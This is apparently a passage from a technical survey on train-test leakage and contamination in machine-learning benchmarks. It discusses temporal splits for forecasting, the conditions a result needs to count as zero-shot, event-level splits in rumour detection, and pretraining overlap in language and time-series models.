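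Excluding the crossing events has the drawback that Weytjens and De Weerdt describe. If events start evenly over time, about 35% of the 60-day events that start in the three-month evaluation window also close in it, compared with 78% in the nine-month training window. For 10-day events, the figures are 89% and 96%. The evaluation set should therefore contain shorter events than the training set, and the published figures are consistent with this. The average number of forecast dates per event is 4.0 in training and 3.5 in evaluation. In the part of the collection that ALPHABET uses, the median forecast horizon is 8 days in training and 6 in the test. Other filters may contribute to these differences.

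The remedy from the process logs would work here too. The crossing events aren't in training, so their later forecast dates could go into the evaluation set without leakage. Anyone copying the design should also apply the date rule to the scheduled deadline rather than the day the market settled. Otherwise, a question with a distant deadline is included only if its answer came early.

An agent that uses search needs a time split for its search results as well. Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "wuhan" with results restricted to dates before December 2018, and the city's virology institute featured prominently, presumably because the search engine's ranking reflected the later pandemic. Forecast-Dojo replaces live search with a fixed archive of 18.8 million news articles and removes those dated after the forecast date before ranking the rest. The ranking model dates from 2025, so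 it can't have learned which stories became important in 2026. An article with an incorrect, early date would still get through.

Training on these events improved forecasts of later ones, as measured by the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened (lower is better). Ye, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on records of a larger model's research, and its Brier score on the 230 evaluation events fell from 0.924 to 0.749. The ALPHABET method, which rewards a model directly for good forecasts, lowered the score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on a single date per event lowered it only to 0.668.

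In multi-date training, a model can memorise an event's outcome from one date and repeat it at another, which would earn rewards without any forecasting skill. If the model had mainly learned to do this, the extra dates shouldn't have helped on new events, but in that comparison they did. They helped most with forecasts more than two weeks ahead, which also suggests that the model learned more than short-range prediction.

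The validation set in ALPHABET is less well separated. Its 80 events don't appear in training, but they close in January or February 2026, and the training forecasts run until 28 February. A training event that closed in late February can therefore reveal something about a validation event that closed in January. The researchers use this set to choose settings and which version of the model to keep, so any such leakage would favour versions that have memorised outcomes. It can't inflate the test scores, because the test events come later. Ending the training data in December would avoid the problem but would lose the two most recent months.

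### When separate events share a cause

Separate entries on a prediction market often depend on the same thing. For example, a strike could decide both whether a port reopens by April and whether a carmaker misses its sales target. Forecast-Dojo and ALPHABET compare event identifiers, which can't reveal such a link.

Under a time split, a link between a training event and a test event is harmless if the training event closed before the test event began, because a forecaster in real use could also know how the first had turned out. The link does harm if the events overlap in time and are on different sides of a split, as can happen between training and validation in ALPHABET. Linking events by hand, or through the news articles they share, would help, but major causes affect so many events that the result could be one giant connected component.

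Test questions whose answers share a cause create a different problem, which no split can remove. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a backtest set in September 2024 with questions about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. Suppose there are 100 yes/no questions, the election decides all of them, and each candidate has an even chance. If each question is scored by the squared error of the probability given to "yes", an honest forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who answers as if one candidate were certain to win gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1, with an average of 0.5. This second forecaster does worse on average but beats the honest one half the time. If many models are compared, the one with the best score will probably be one that guessed the election correctly.

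They recommend testing on several separate periods and moving both the starting date of the forecasts and the closing dates, so that each big event influences only one period. If three periods each depend on a different 50/50 event, the gambler gets a perfect score in all three only one time in eight. ALPHABET's Brier score also improved on a second benchmark, FutureX, but both tests cover March to May 2026, so they count as one period.

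### Adjusting a backtest score

Finding every related event may be impossible, but one can try to estimate how much they add to the score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) does this for language models whose training data includes news from after the date they are supposed to forecast from. In their account, later events shape both the answer to a question and what is written about the world after that date, so a model can learn about the answer from that text even if the question itself never appears in its training data.

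Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leakage doesn't work. The check compares a model's scores on questions settled before and after its *training cutoff*, the date on which its training data end. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. (Here and below, the score is the squared error on yes/no questions, so it runs from 0 to 1.) Training data are legitimately more informative about the months close to the cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

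They also prove that scores alone can't separate honest error from the benefit of leakage. The observed error before the cutoff is the honest error minus that benefit. If the observed error is 0.15, the honest error could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and adding more questions doesn't narrow that range.

Even partial leakage has a large effect on the error. Suppose that, without leakage, the forecast for an event that happens is 60%, which gives a squared error of $0.4^2=0.16$. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. In general, leakage that moves a forecast by a share $w$ of the distance to the truth removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the squared error.

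Measuring the effect of leakage requires a reference from outside the backtest, and two kinds can work. One is a precisely known training cutoff. Forecasting skill should change gradually over time, but a model can only have memorised outcomes from before the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at the cutoff is a sign of leakage. This method measures leakage only for questions settled close to the cutoff.

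The other is a control model that has no leakage on the same questions and whose knowledge fades with time in a similar way. Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.14 on questions settled before its cutoff to 0.20 on later ones, while the control's rises from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. The control's increase of 0.03 is due to fading knowledge, so the other 0.03 of the tested model's increase is due to leakage. The adjusted error before the cutoff is $0.14+0.03=0.17$. The method's main advantage when links are hard to find is that nobody needs to list which events or articles are related.

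Zhang and Stadie checked the method by planting leakage. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents about 988 questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy with outcomes did better, and its advantage grew with the number of documents per question, from about 0.01 with one document to 0.063 with 64. The sudden-rise method detected the leakage but overstated it, giving 0.052 when the true average was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model also became too inclined to answer "no", which hurt it on questions after the cutoff.

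The control has to be well matched. Using the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control for a recent model gave an estimated leakage of 0.055. With a better-matched control, the estimate was no longer significantly above zero. Adjusting the score also doesn't solve the problem of many answers depending on one election, because the adjusted score is still an average over a particular set of questions.

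Among current models, the method found one clear jump, of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, based on 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after. Four leading models, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when the controls came from other companies. But those tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11. Planted leakage produced effects that large only with many documents per question, so the tests would have missed the benefit from a single related article.

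## What has to be unseen for a result to count as zero-shot

Keeping training and test items apart doesn't make a result zero-shot. If a collection has 1,000 photographs of zebras, a split can put 800 in training and 200 in the test set without sharing a photograph, but the model has still learned what a zebra looks like. The split has to hold out every example of whatever is claimed to be new:

| Claim | What to keep out of training | Disjoint items, but not zero-shot |
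|---|---|---|
| new class | all labelled examples of the test classes | other photographs of zebras |
| new task | all datasets that teach the same task | other questions of the same type |
| new event or collection | everything about that event or from that collection | other posts about the same event |

"Training" here covers every stage in which any part of the model learned, including stages that somebody else carried out years earlier.

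### Classes the feature extractor already knew

In 2017, a zero-shot image classifier usually had two parts. A neural network trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K turned each image into a list of numbers, and a smaller model learned to match these numbers to descriptions of classes. Researchers kept the test classes out of the smaller model's training, but some of those classes were among the 1,000 used to train the network.

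Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, counted the overlaps. In AWA1, a collection of 50 kinds of animal, six of the ten test classes were in ImageNet-1K, including the leopard and the giant panda. So were seven of the 12 test classes in aPY, a collection of everyday objects and animals, but only one of the 50 in the bird collection CUB. They drew new splits with no test class in ImageNet-1K and reran 13 methods. These are the accuracies of five of them, in percent:

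| Method | AWA1, old → new | CUB, old → new | aPY, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.6 → 53.0 | 33.4 → 33.3 | 8.3 → 8.3 |
| GFZSL | 80.5 → 68.3 | 53.0 → 49.3 | 51.3 → 38.4 |
| ALE | 78.6 → 59.9 | 53.2 → 54.9 | 30.9 → 39.7 |
| SJE | 76.7 → 65.6 | 55.3 → 53.9 | 32.0 → 32.9 |
| SYNC | 72.2 → 54.0 | 54.1 → 55.6 | 39.7 → 23.9 |

On AWA1, all 13 methods lost between 9 and 28 points, and SAE fell from first place to ninth. On CUB, where only one class overlapped, little changed. Leakage would explain both results, but it would not explain why nine of the 13 methods did better on the new aPY split, when more than half of the old test classes were in ImageNet-1K. The new splits have different test classes, and the aPY one also has less than half as many training images, so the differences combine leakage with changes in difficulty.

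Research on recognising actions in videos had the same problem with Kinetics-400, a collection of 400 actions that researchers commonly use for pretraining. Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021), in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, state two conditions for the set of test classes:

$$Y_{\text{test}}\cap Y_{\text{train}}=\varnothing\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_{\text{test}}\cap Y_{\text{pretrain}}=\varnothing$$

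Earlier work had generally met only the first condition. The second cannot be checked from class names alone, because "typing" in UCF101 looks like "using computer" in Kinetics. Gowda and colleagues therefore ran a Kinetics-trained network on the videos to see which label it chose, compared the class names with a language model, and reviewed the matches by hand. They also treated a class as seen if Kinetics had a broader version of it, as with "cricket shot" and "playing cricket". "Pizza tossing" stayed unseen because nobody tosses the dough in the Kinetics videos of "making pizza".

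By this standard, 70 of the 101 classes in UCF101 and 29 of the 51 in HMDB51 overlapped with Kinetics. Their split, called TruZe, uses the overlapping classes for training and the remaining 31 and 22 for testing. They compared it with the average of ten random splits that had the same numbers of classes:

| Method | Video features | UCF101, random → TruZe | HMDB51, random → TruZe |
|---|---|---|---|
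| SYNC | hand-crafted | 22.1 → 15.3 | 18.1 → 11.6 |
| BiDiLEL | hand-crafted | 21.3 → 15.7 | 18.4 → 10.5 |
| OD | learned | 28.4 → 22.9 | 30.6 → 21.7 |
| CLASTER | learned | 47.1 → 45.2 | 36.6 → 33.2 |
| E2E | learned without the overlapping classes | 46.6 → 45.5 | 33.2 → 31.5 |

Gowda and colleagues attribute the drops to the overlap with Kinetics. However, methods with hand-crafted features, which learned nothing from Kinetics, lost about as much as OD. The TruZe test classes are probably harder in themselves, because they are the actions least like anything in Kinetics, while all the training classes resemble Kinetics classes, so training helps the model less on them. TruZe is still the right split for a claim about new classes, but the drop doesn't measure how much leakage had raised the scores.

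There are two other ways to get unseen classes. E2E was trained from scratch on Kinetics with the overlapping classes removed, which takes a lot of compute. *Telling Stories for Common Sense Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2023) uses a split that needs no new training, in which a model trained on Kinetics-400 has to recognise 220 classes from the later Kinetics-600.

*Is Temporal Prompting All We Need For Limited Labeled Action Recognition?* (2025) still uses TruZe and reports 79.6% on its UCF101 classes and 48.6% on its HMDB51 classes, far above E2E. But the paper's model builds on CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web, and TruZe only excludes classes that occur in Kinetics. The result is therefore zero-shot with respect to Kinetics, but CLIP's training data may have included captioned images of the same actions.

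### Familiar relations between new objects

A split can also hold out only part of an item's content. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) presents 10,972 pairs of a photograph and a caption, such as "The cow is ahead of the person", and a model has to classify each caption as true or false. Under a random split, a model can learn which objects usually appear together and how they are usually arranged. The "zero-shot" split assigns each kind of object to only one of train, dev or test, so a model trained on captions about dogs is not tested on dogs. Spatial relations such as "behind" and "under" still occur in both train and test.

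Each caption names two objects, and an item stays in the dataset only if both belong to the same set. That leaves 5,560 items: 4,713 for training, 231 for dev and 616 for test. If all objects were equally common, assigning 50%, 20% and 30% of them to the three sets should keep about $0.5^2+0.2^2+0.3^2=38\%$ of the items. The actual share is 51%, presumably because several of the most common objects were assigned to training.

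| Model | Random split | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| ViLT | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| VisualBERT | 55.2% | 51.0% |
| CLIP, without further training | 56.0% | 54.5% |

Guessing gets about half of the items right, and people get 95%. LXMERT and ViLT swapped ranks, but with 616 test items each score has a standard error of about two points, so the swap means little. The smaller training set probably doesn't explain the drops, since both models had nearly stopped improving with more data.

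Accuracy on captions about distance, such as "near" and "far from", fell from almost 75% to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that what counts as near depends on the objects, since a person near an oven is much closer to it than a person near a train is to the train. A model that has learned typical distances for familiar objects can't apply them to new ones.

The split tests whether a model can apply "behind" to an object, such as a cow, that no training caption mentions. It does not test whether LXMERT can recognise unfamiliar objects, because LXMERT relies on an object detector that had already learned to recognise many kinds of object.

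### Holding out a whole type of task

*Instruction tuning* trains a language model on many tasks written as instructions, in the hope that it will also follow instructions for new ones. Some researchers have called a task unseen if its dataset wasn't in training. This condition is weak because a model trained on one collection of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" has learned most of what it needs to label another.

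In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They counted a dataset as unseen only if their model, FLAN, had trained on nothing from any cluster containing that dataset. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model without that cluster's datasets.

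"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also excludes from training any clusters judged too close to the one being tested. When testing natural language inference, it excludes paraphrase detection as well, and vice versa, because two sentences are paraphrases if each follows from the other. When testing reading comprehension, it excludes a mixed cluster of reading and commonsense questions.

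Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment of tasks to clusters is partly subjective. One questionable choice was to put OpenBookQA under reading comprehension and ARC under answering questions from memory, since both consist of multiple-choice questions about school science. The rules therefore allowed a model to train on ARC before being tested on OpenBookQA. OpenBookQA is one of the six datasets on which FLAN clearly beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Training on ARC may have contributed to that result, but finding out would require retraining FLAN without it.

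Borders matter for the paper's main conclusion too. As Wei and colleagues added clusters to the training mix, from one to seven, performance on three held-out clusters generally rose. The model might have been learning to follow instructions, or each new cluster might have made it likelier that something in training resembled the test. Another of their experiments favours the first explanation. Models trained on the same datasets without written instructions did substantially worse on new tasks, although the resemblance between the datasets was the same. (Part of that gap could come from the unfamiliar format of the test prompts.)

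The developers of today's large models train them on nearly every common type of task, so no cluster is left to hold out. A team that controls one stage of training can still use the method there, for example by leaving inference tasks out of its instruction tuning and measuring how much the tuning improves performance on them. That shows what the tuning transfers, but the model may still have seen inference tasks in pretraining. For a finished model from another company, "zero-shot" on a familiar type of task can only mean that the prompt contained no worked examples.

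### Leaving out one news event at a time

In rumour detection, the event alone can predict much of the label, even when the test items are new. PHEME is a collection of 6,425 Twitter conversations about nine news events, including the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Sydney siege. Journalists labelled its 2,402 rumours as true, false or unverified. The labels depend heavily on the event. Of the rumours about the Ferguson unrest, 94% are unverified, and of those about a supposed Prince concert in Toronto, 97% are false. Predicting each event's most common label would be right for about 70% of the rumours, compared with about 44% for always predicting "true".

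In *All-in-one*, Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) train on all events but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each event. They consider this harder than the official split of RumourEval, a related collection, but closer to real use. Most RumourEval test rumours concern events that also occur in training.

In *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, Wu and Hooi (2022) tested eight models twice, first with posts split at random and then with all posts about an event kept in the same split. The four labels are about equally common in each collection, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows the range of accuracies across the eight models.

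| Collection | Posts | Events | Random split | Events kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | 298 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 818 | 182 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME (balanced sample) | 973 | 9 | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

In Twitter15 and Twitter16, every post about an event has the same label. All 80 posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker are labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name, so a model can classify those 78 by learning to associate the name with "true". PHEME labels posts individually, and a random split raised scores less on that dataset. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) found a similar gap with a single model on PHEME. The model's F-score was 77.4 with a random split and 37.5 points lower when events were kept apart.

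A model can still use shortcuts when training and test events are kept separate. Twitter16 combines posts from several earlier collections, and all the posts from one of these are labelled "true" and spread unusually fast. These posts cover many events, so an event split can put some in training and others in the test set. A model can then identify the collection instead of assessing the rumour.

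"Unseen" can also refer to a single rumour rather than a whole event. *Hawkes Process Classification through Discriminative Modeling of Text* (2020), which classifies how people respond to rumours, runs one test that leaves out a single rumour and another that leaves out the whole event. The first test suits a newsroom that has already labelled some rumours about a siege and wants help with the next one, while the second suits the start of a new crisis, when no rumours about it have been labelled.

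Forecast-Dojo also separates its events by date, but none of these rumour tests does. When the Ferguson unrest of August 2014 is the test event, the training data include the Charlie Hebdo attack of January 2015.

### Similar events and similar products

Invented events have no official identity, so splitting them requires a rule for when two are the same. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) contains 877,000 everyday inferences about 24,000 short event phrases. Given "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", for example, a model has to predict that Y will be grateful. *ATOMIC* splits the event phrases 80/10/10 into train, dev and test sets, and keeps phrases with the same first two content words in the same set. "X drinks coffee at work" therefore stays with "X drinks coffee in the morning", but "X sips coffee" can go in a different set.

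This rule is easy to apply and catches many close variants, but it compares words, not meanings. A baseline that looks up a similar training event scored higher than all the trained models on two of the nine types of inference, both about the effect on other people. That may be because answers such as "feels happy" suit many events. The score is also a rough measure, since it counts shared wording. A good score on these two types is therefore weak evidence of reasoning about new events.

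*Zero-Shot Recommender Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2021) sets stricter conditions. Its recommender trains on one dataset and is applied to another that has no users or items in common with the first and doesn't overlap with it in time. It uses item descriptions to handle new items. It may take a new user's earlier purchases as input, but it doesn't train on them.

In one test, the model was trained on Amazon's grocery section and tested on Prime Pantry, another Amazon shop. Its 20 suggestions included the next purchase 5.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the best model trained on Prime Pantry itself and 0.2% for random suggestions. In another test, all articles about the NFL, the American football league, were held out, and the model was trained on news about other sports.

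The grocery test uses different products for training and testing, but both shops sell the same kinds of goods. In one of the paper's examples, the recommender learned from a customer who bought one brand of coconut water in four flavours, and then correctly suggested a second flavour of a fruit drink. That is useful for a new grocery shop, but it doesn't show that the model would work for a furniture shop.

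### Why the dev set must be zero-shot too

Suppose a team holds out ten animal classes and chooses its model's settings by checking which ones work best on other photographs of the same ten animals. The model never trains on these photographs, but their labels affect which settings the team picks, so the choice favors those ten classes. Xian and colleagues ran a method called SSE on AWA1 and got 64.9% when they chose its settings on separate classes, but 73.8% when they tuned them on the test set itself. Tuning on different photographs of the test classes would probably give a smaller gain, for the same reason.

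FLAN's best-known result has a mild form of this problem. Wei and colleagues wrote up to ten instructions for each dataset. FLAN beat GPT-3 without worked examples on 20 of 25 datasets when they used the instruction that did best on each dataset's dev set. The model had no training on the task, but they used labelled examples of the task to choose its instructions. They also report the average over all instructions, which is the better figure for a zero-shot claim because it doesn't require labelled examples to choose an instruction.

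In rumour detection, Kochkina and colleagues tuned their model on the Charlie Hebdo event, which is also one of the test events and supplies 19% of PHEME's rumours. *Neural Language Model Based Training Data Augmentation* (Han, Gao and Ciravegna, 2019) reports a more serious fault in the original code, where the validation sets were identical to the test sets.

A dev set that shares nothing with the test set can still select the wrong version of a model if it resembles the training data. Ding and colleagues ran this risk by setting aside 10% of the training users for validation. Those users were new, but their data covered the same products and period as the training data.

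Xian and colleagues call separate dev classes necessary for tuning, and they set aside 13 of AWA1's 40 training classes. But they required only the test classes to be absent from ImageNet-1K, so a network trained on it may have seen the dev classes. The problem is worse in TruZe, where all 70 UCF101 training classes overlap with Kinetics. A network trained on Kinetics has seen any dev classes taken from those 70, but not the test classes. A team could avoid this by using ten of TruZe's 31 unseen classes for dev and testing on the other 21.

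Dev sets of this kind are often small. In the spatial reasoning data, 231 dev items give a standard error of about three points, which is too large to distinguish similar versions. Rotating the held-out part helps. With five news events, a team can hold out each pair in turn, train a model on the other three, use one held-out event for dev and the other for test, and then swap them. This takes ten training runs per setting instead of five, and each event serves as dev data four times without influencing its own test score.

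## When the pretraining data already contain related items

A team that trains its own model can keep related items out of training. But most teams that report zero-shot scores today test a model that a company has already trained on a large part of the web. Such a model's score depends on whether the pretraining data contain the benchmark's questions or texts about the same events, not on how the benchmark is split.

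Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, trace the problem to a change in who chooses the data. Benchmark designers used to specify both the training set and the test set. Now the model's developer chooses the training data and often keeps them secret, while somebody else chooses the test set and often publishes it. Copies of the published benchmark then turn up among the web pages that developers collect, which causes direct leakage. Many benchmarks also ask about text that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. A developer who filters out every question will still train on the articles, which causes indirect leakage. Evaluators can also cause leakage, since the company running a model may store the questions they send and train a later model on them.

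### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of benchmark items, which they could do because its developers, unlike most, release that data. They converted all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining text into vectors. For each test item, they sampled from the 0.1% of training texts with the most similar vectors and had a language model judge whether each one was a duplicate. This check was needed because even among the most similar pairs, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

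The search found semantic duplicates for 76% of the CodeForces programming-contest problems and for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. These are probably undercounts, because the search covered only a small part of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. The Olmo team had already tried hard to filter out duplicates.

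A duplicate in the training data needn't raise the score. To find out whether it does, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves and on a second benchmark from a similar field. Accuracies are in percent:

| Benchmark | Duplicates used | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
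| MuSR | exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | new stories, altered clues | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | rewritten versions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |

Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks mostly improved scores on those same tasks, which looks like memorisation. Rewritten versions helped less with those tasks but also raised the score on the other half of the benchmark. On the MuSR mysteries, the two halves gained equally whichever duplicates the model trained on. On ZebraLogic, however, paraphrases barely helped, and training on puzzles with shuffled clues, a new subject and new wording lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about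 half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, so its accuracy before this training is not a clean baseline. Texts with similar vectors that weren't duplicates gave no clear gain on MuSR or MBPP, so the benefit doesn't come from a shared topic alone.

These models trained on little besides duplicates. For a more realistic dose, Spiesberger and colleagues started from MBPP, where 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates. That makes about 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They then put four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into a set of 10,000 training examples, 500 in all, and trained three models on it for ten passes. The table shows how far each model ended up ahead of the same model trained on 10,000 clean examples, in percentage points:

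| Model | Duplicated mysteries | Other mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Olmo's figure for the other mysteries is shaky because the two versions did equally well on them after five passes, and the later gap came partly from the clean version getting worse. The two Qwen models already had the advantage by the fifth pass. The dose came from MBPP, which consists of simple tasks that many people have written about, whereas Olmo 3's later training stages contained no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows what such a dose would do to a MuSR score, but not that Olmo's own score is too high.

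### Leakage or practice?

The other half of the mysteries had no duplicates in training, so the gain there can't come from knowing their answers. If that gain measures the effect of practice, practice on this kind of puzzle adds 10 or 11 points. The duplicated half gained 3 to 6 points more, which is roughly the effect of having seen duplicates of those items.

Under the swap test, practice counts as learning rather than leakage. But whether it is leakage also depends on what the score is meant to predict. Someone who wants a model to solve MuSR-style mysteries can take the higher score at face value, because the model has become better at them. If the improvement is limited to MuSR, though, the score will mislead anyone who uses it to measure reasoning over long texts.

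It is hard to tell whether it does stop there. Olmo's near-chance scores on the detective benchmark are weak evidence that it does, and Qwen3-8B improved modestly on that benchmark. After training on rewritten MBPP tasks, Olmo gained almost 12 points on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks. This gain looks like a model learning to write small functions, and calling that leakage seems odd. Still, neither result is zero-shot in the sense of being on a new task.

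Exact copies may work differently from related items. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes small language models pretrained on web text with a known number of copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. More copies raised the scores through memorisation, not broader skill. This fits the MBPP result, where rewritten tasks helped with new tasks and exact copies hardly did. A filter that removes only exact copies would therefore leave in the material that helps with new tasks.

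Spiesberger and colleagues discuss an objection to their whole project, which is that developers may no longer aim for models that can handle unfamiliar tasks, and may prefer to cover every common task in training. If the resulting models are useful, it may not matter that they were trained on tasks like those in the test. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, but reply that developers should then say so, and that good coverage may still not be equivalent to handling something new. The reply seems right for anyone reading a benchmark score, because a score that comes from coverage predicts little about tasks for which nobody prepared training material.

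### Forecasting models that trained on the test period

A *time-series foundation model* trains on a large collection of series, such as electricity demand, traffic and share prices, and then makes "zero-shot" forecasts, meaning forecasts of series it didn't train on. Meyer and colleagues traced how 22 published models had used 401 datasets and found that only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. That leaves about 24 datasets for a fair comparison of all 22. One dataset of Australian electricity demand was used to pretrain Lag-Llama and Timer, but also to test Chronos and TimesFM zero-shot.

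Dataset names don't reliably show whether collections overlap. A different electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. The Monash collection contains the Australian data and, under another name, part of the same data divided by 1,000. Two repositories have car-ride datasets with the same name and cited source, but one contains Uber's rides and the other Lyft's. Developers also disagree about whether hourly and daily versions of one series count as separate. Meyer and colleagues argue that they don't, because both show the same trends and seasonal patterns.

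One experiment measured indirect leakage by training a small neural network from scratch to forecast the S&P 500 during the COVID-19 crash. The training data excluded the S&P 500 but included seven other stock indices, which ended in December 2019 in one version and continued through December 2020 in the other. Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was 217 without the overlapping data and 190 with it, about 12% lower. The version with the overlap did better in eight of ten runs. After 1 May there was no difference.

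The difference of 27 has a standard error of about 10 across the ten runs, but all the runs cover the same crash, so this error doesn't reflect how much other crises might differ. The comparison also doesn't show what the network learned. Its stock data began in 2015 at the earliest, so the clean version had never seen a comparable crash. The other version may have recognised this particular crash, or only learned that share prices sometimes collapse. Giving the clean version data from the 2008 crash would help to separate these two explanations.

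Rodrigo and Ortiz found a larger effect in a demonstration cited by Meyer and colleagues. They forecast metro journeys in Madrid with a model trained on bus, train and road traffic. Its error was 43% lower when the training data extended through the test period. Nearly all the training data were closely related to the test series, so this is close to the case where leakage would reduce error most.

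### Rain gauges with and without leakage

Neither experiment used one of the large models that people download. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested four sizes of Chronos on daily rainfall in the United States. Chronos's training files contain records from some rain gauges in a national network but, as far as the published list of datasets shows, not from others. Yang and colleagues checked 299 stretches from the first set of gauges, day by day, against the training files. They compared these with 300 stretches from the other gauges, also from 2010 to 2014. In each test, the model received 512 days of rainfall and forecast the next 64.

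They measured the error by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what happened. Two more common measures were useless here because they gave every model size almost the same score. About 73% of days are dry, so the model's median forecast is nearly always zero.

The error was higher on the gauges in the training data than on the other gauges, although it should have been lower if training on a gauge helped. For the model with 46 million parameters, it was 139.7 on the gauges in the training data and 134.7 on the others. Part of the reason is that rain at the gauges in the training data was harder to forecast, by a measure that involves no model. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to 3.15, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. A negative difference would be an advantage from training, so the largest advantage inside the interval is 6.46, or 4.8%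 of the error on the other gauges.

Across the four sizes, this upper limit was 4.8% to 5.2%. It rose to between 5.2% and 5.7% when Yang and colleagues treated nearby gauges as groups, because one storm reaches several of them. They also tested five models from other families whose published training data don't list either set of gauges. Those models also did worse on the first set, and using them as controls gave a limit of 5.8%.

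This design could reliably detect a true advantage only if it was about 11.5% or larger, so the study might have missed an advantage of 5%. The limit is lower than 11.5% only because the estimate fell on the opposite side of zero.

### How often a model has to see a series

Yang and colleagues also planted leakage themselves. They took 180 stretches of rainfall, added between 1 and 32 copies of each to 8,000 other stretches, and trained six models from four families on the mixture for ten passes. Some of the copies were exact. Others were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, or blends in which the original made up 30% to 70%. A stretch counted as memorised if the model's error on it fell by clearly more than on 400 stretches that were never in the mixture. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which this happened, with a range where two runs or versions differed:

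| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 8–20 | not detected | not detected |
| TimesFM, two versions | 9–10 | 16–40 | 20–24 |
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | not detected | not detected |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | not detected | one isolated signal |
| Moirai, small version | not by 320 | not detected | not detected |

Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of these rainfall records about once, usually in a piece that only partly matched the test stretch. The chance that it included a particular test stretch whole was about 1 in 550. That would explain why training on a gauge made no visible difference. Memorising was probably also easier in the experiment than in real pretraining, because copies made up 19% of the data and were the last thing the model trained on.

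The evidence on a single exposure to an exact copy is limited. One of ten stretches stood out for the larger Chronos and none of ten for TimesFM, but with so few stretches, the true shares could be as high as 45% and 31%.

### Why the estimates differ

The limit of about 5% and the reduction of about 12% refer to different kinds of leakage, so they don't conflict. Chronos had never trained on the comparison gauges, but it had trained on nearby gauges that recorded the same storms and on a reconstruction of the weather on the same days. The typical comparison stretch had a correlation of 0.63 with a record in the training data. Indirect leakage therefore helps Chronos on both sets of gauges, and the comparison measures only the added effect of training on a gauge's own record. The stock-market experiment measures the effect of indirect leakage, which cancels out in the rain-gauge comparison.

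The overlapping stock prices also made up a much larger share of the training data, about 1 in 130 observations, whereas a single stretch of rainfall is more like one in ten million in a real pretraining corpus. And a crash that pulls every index down together is a stronger common cause than ordinary rain.

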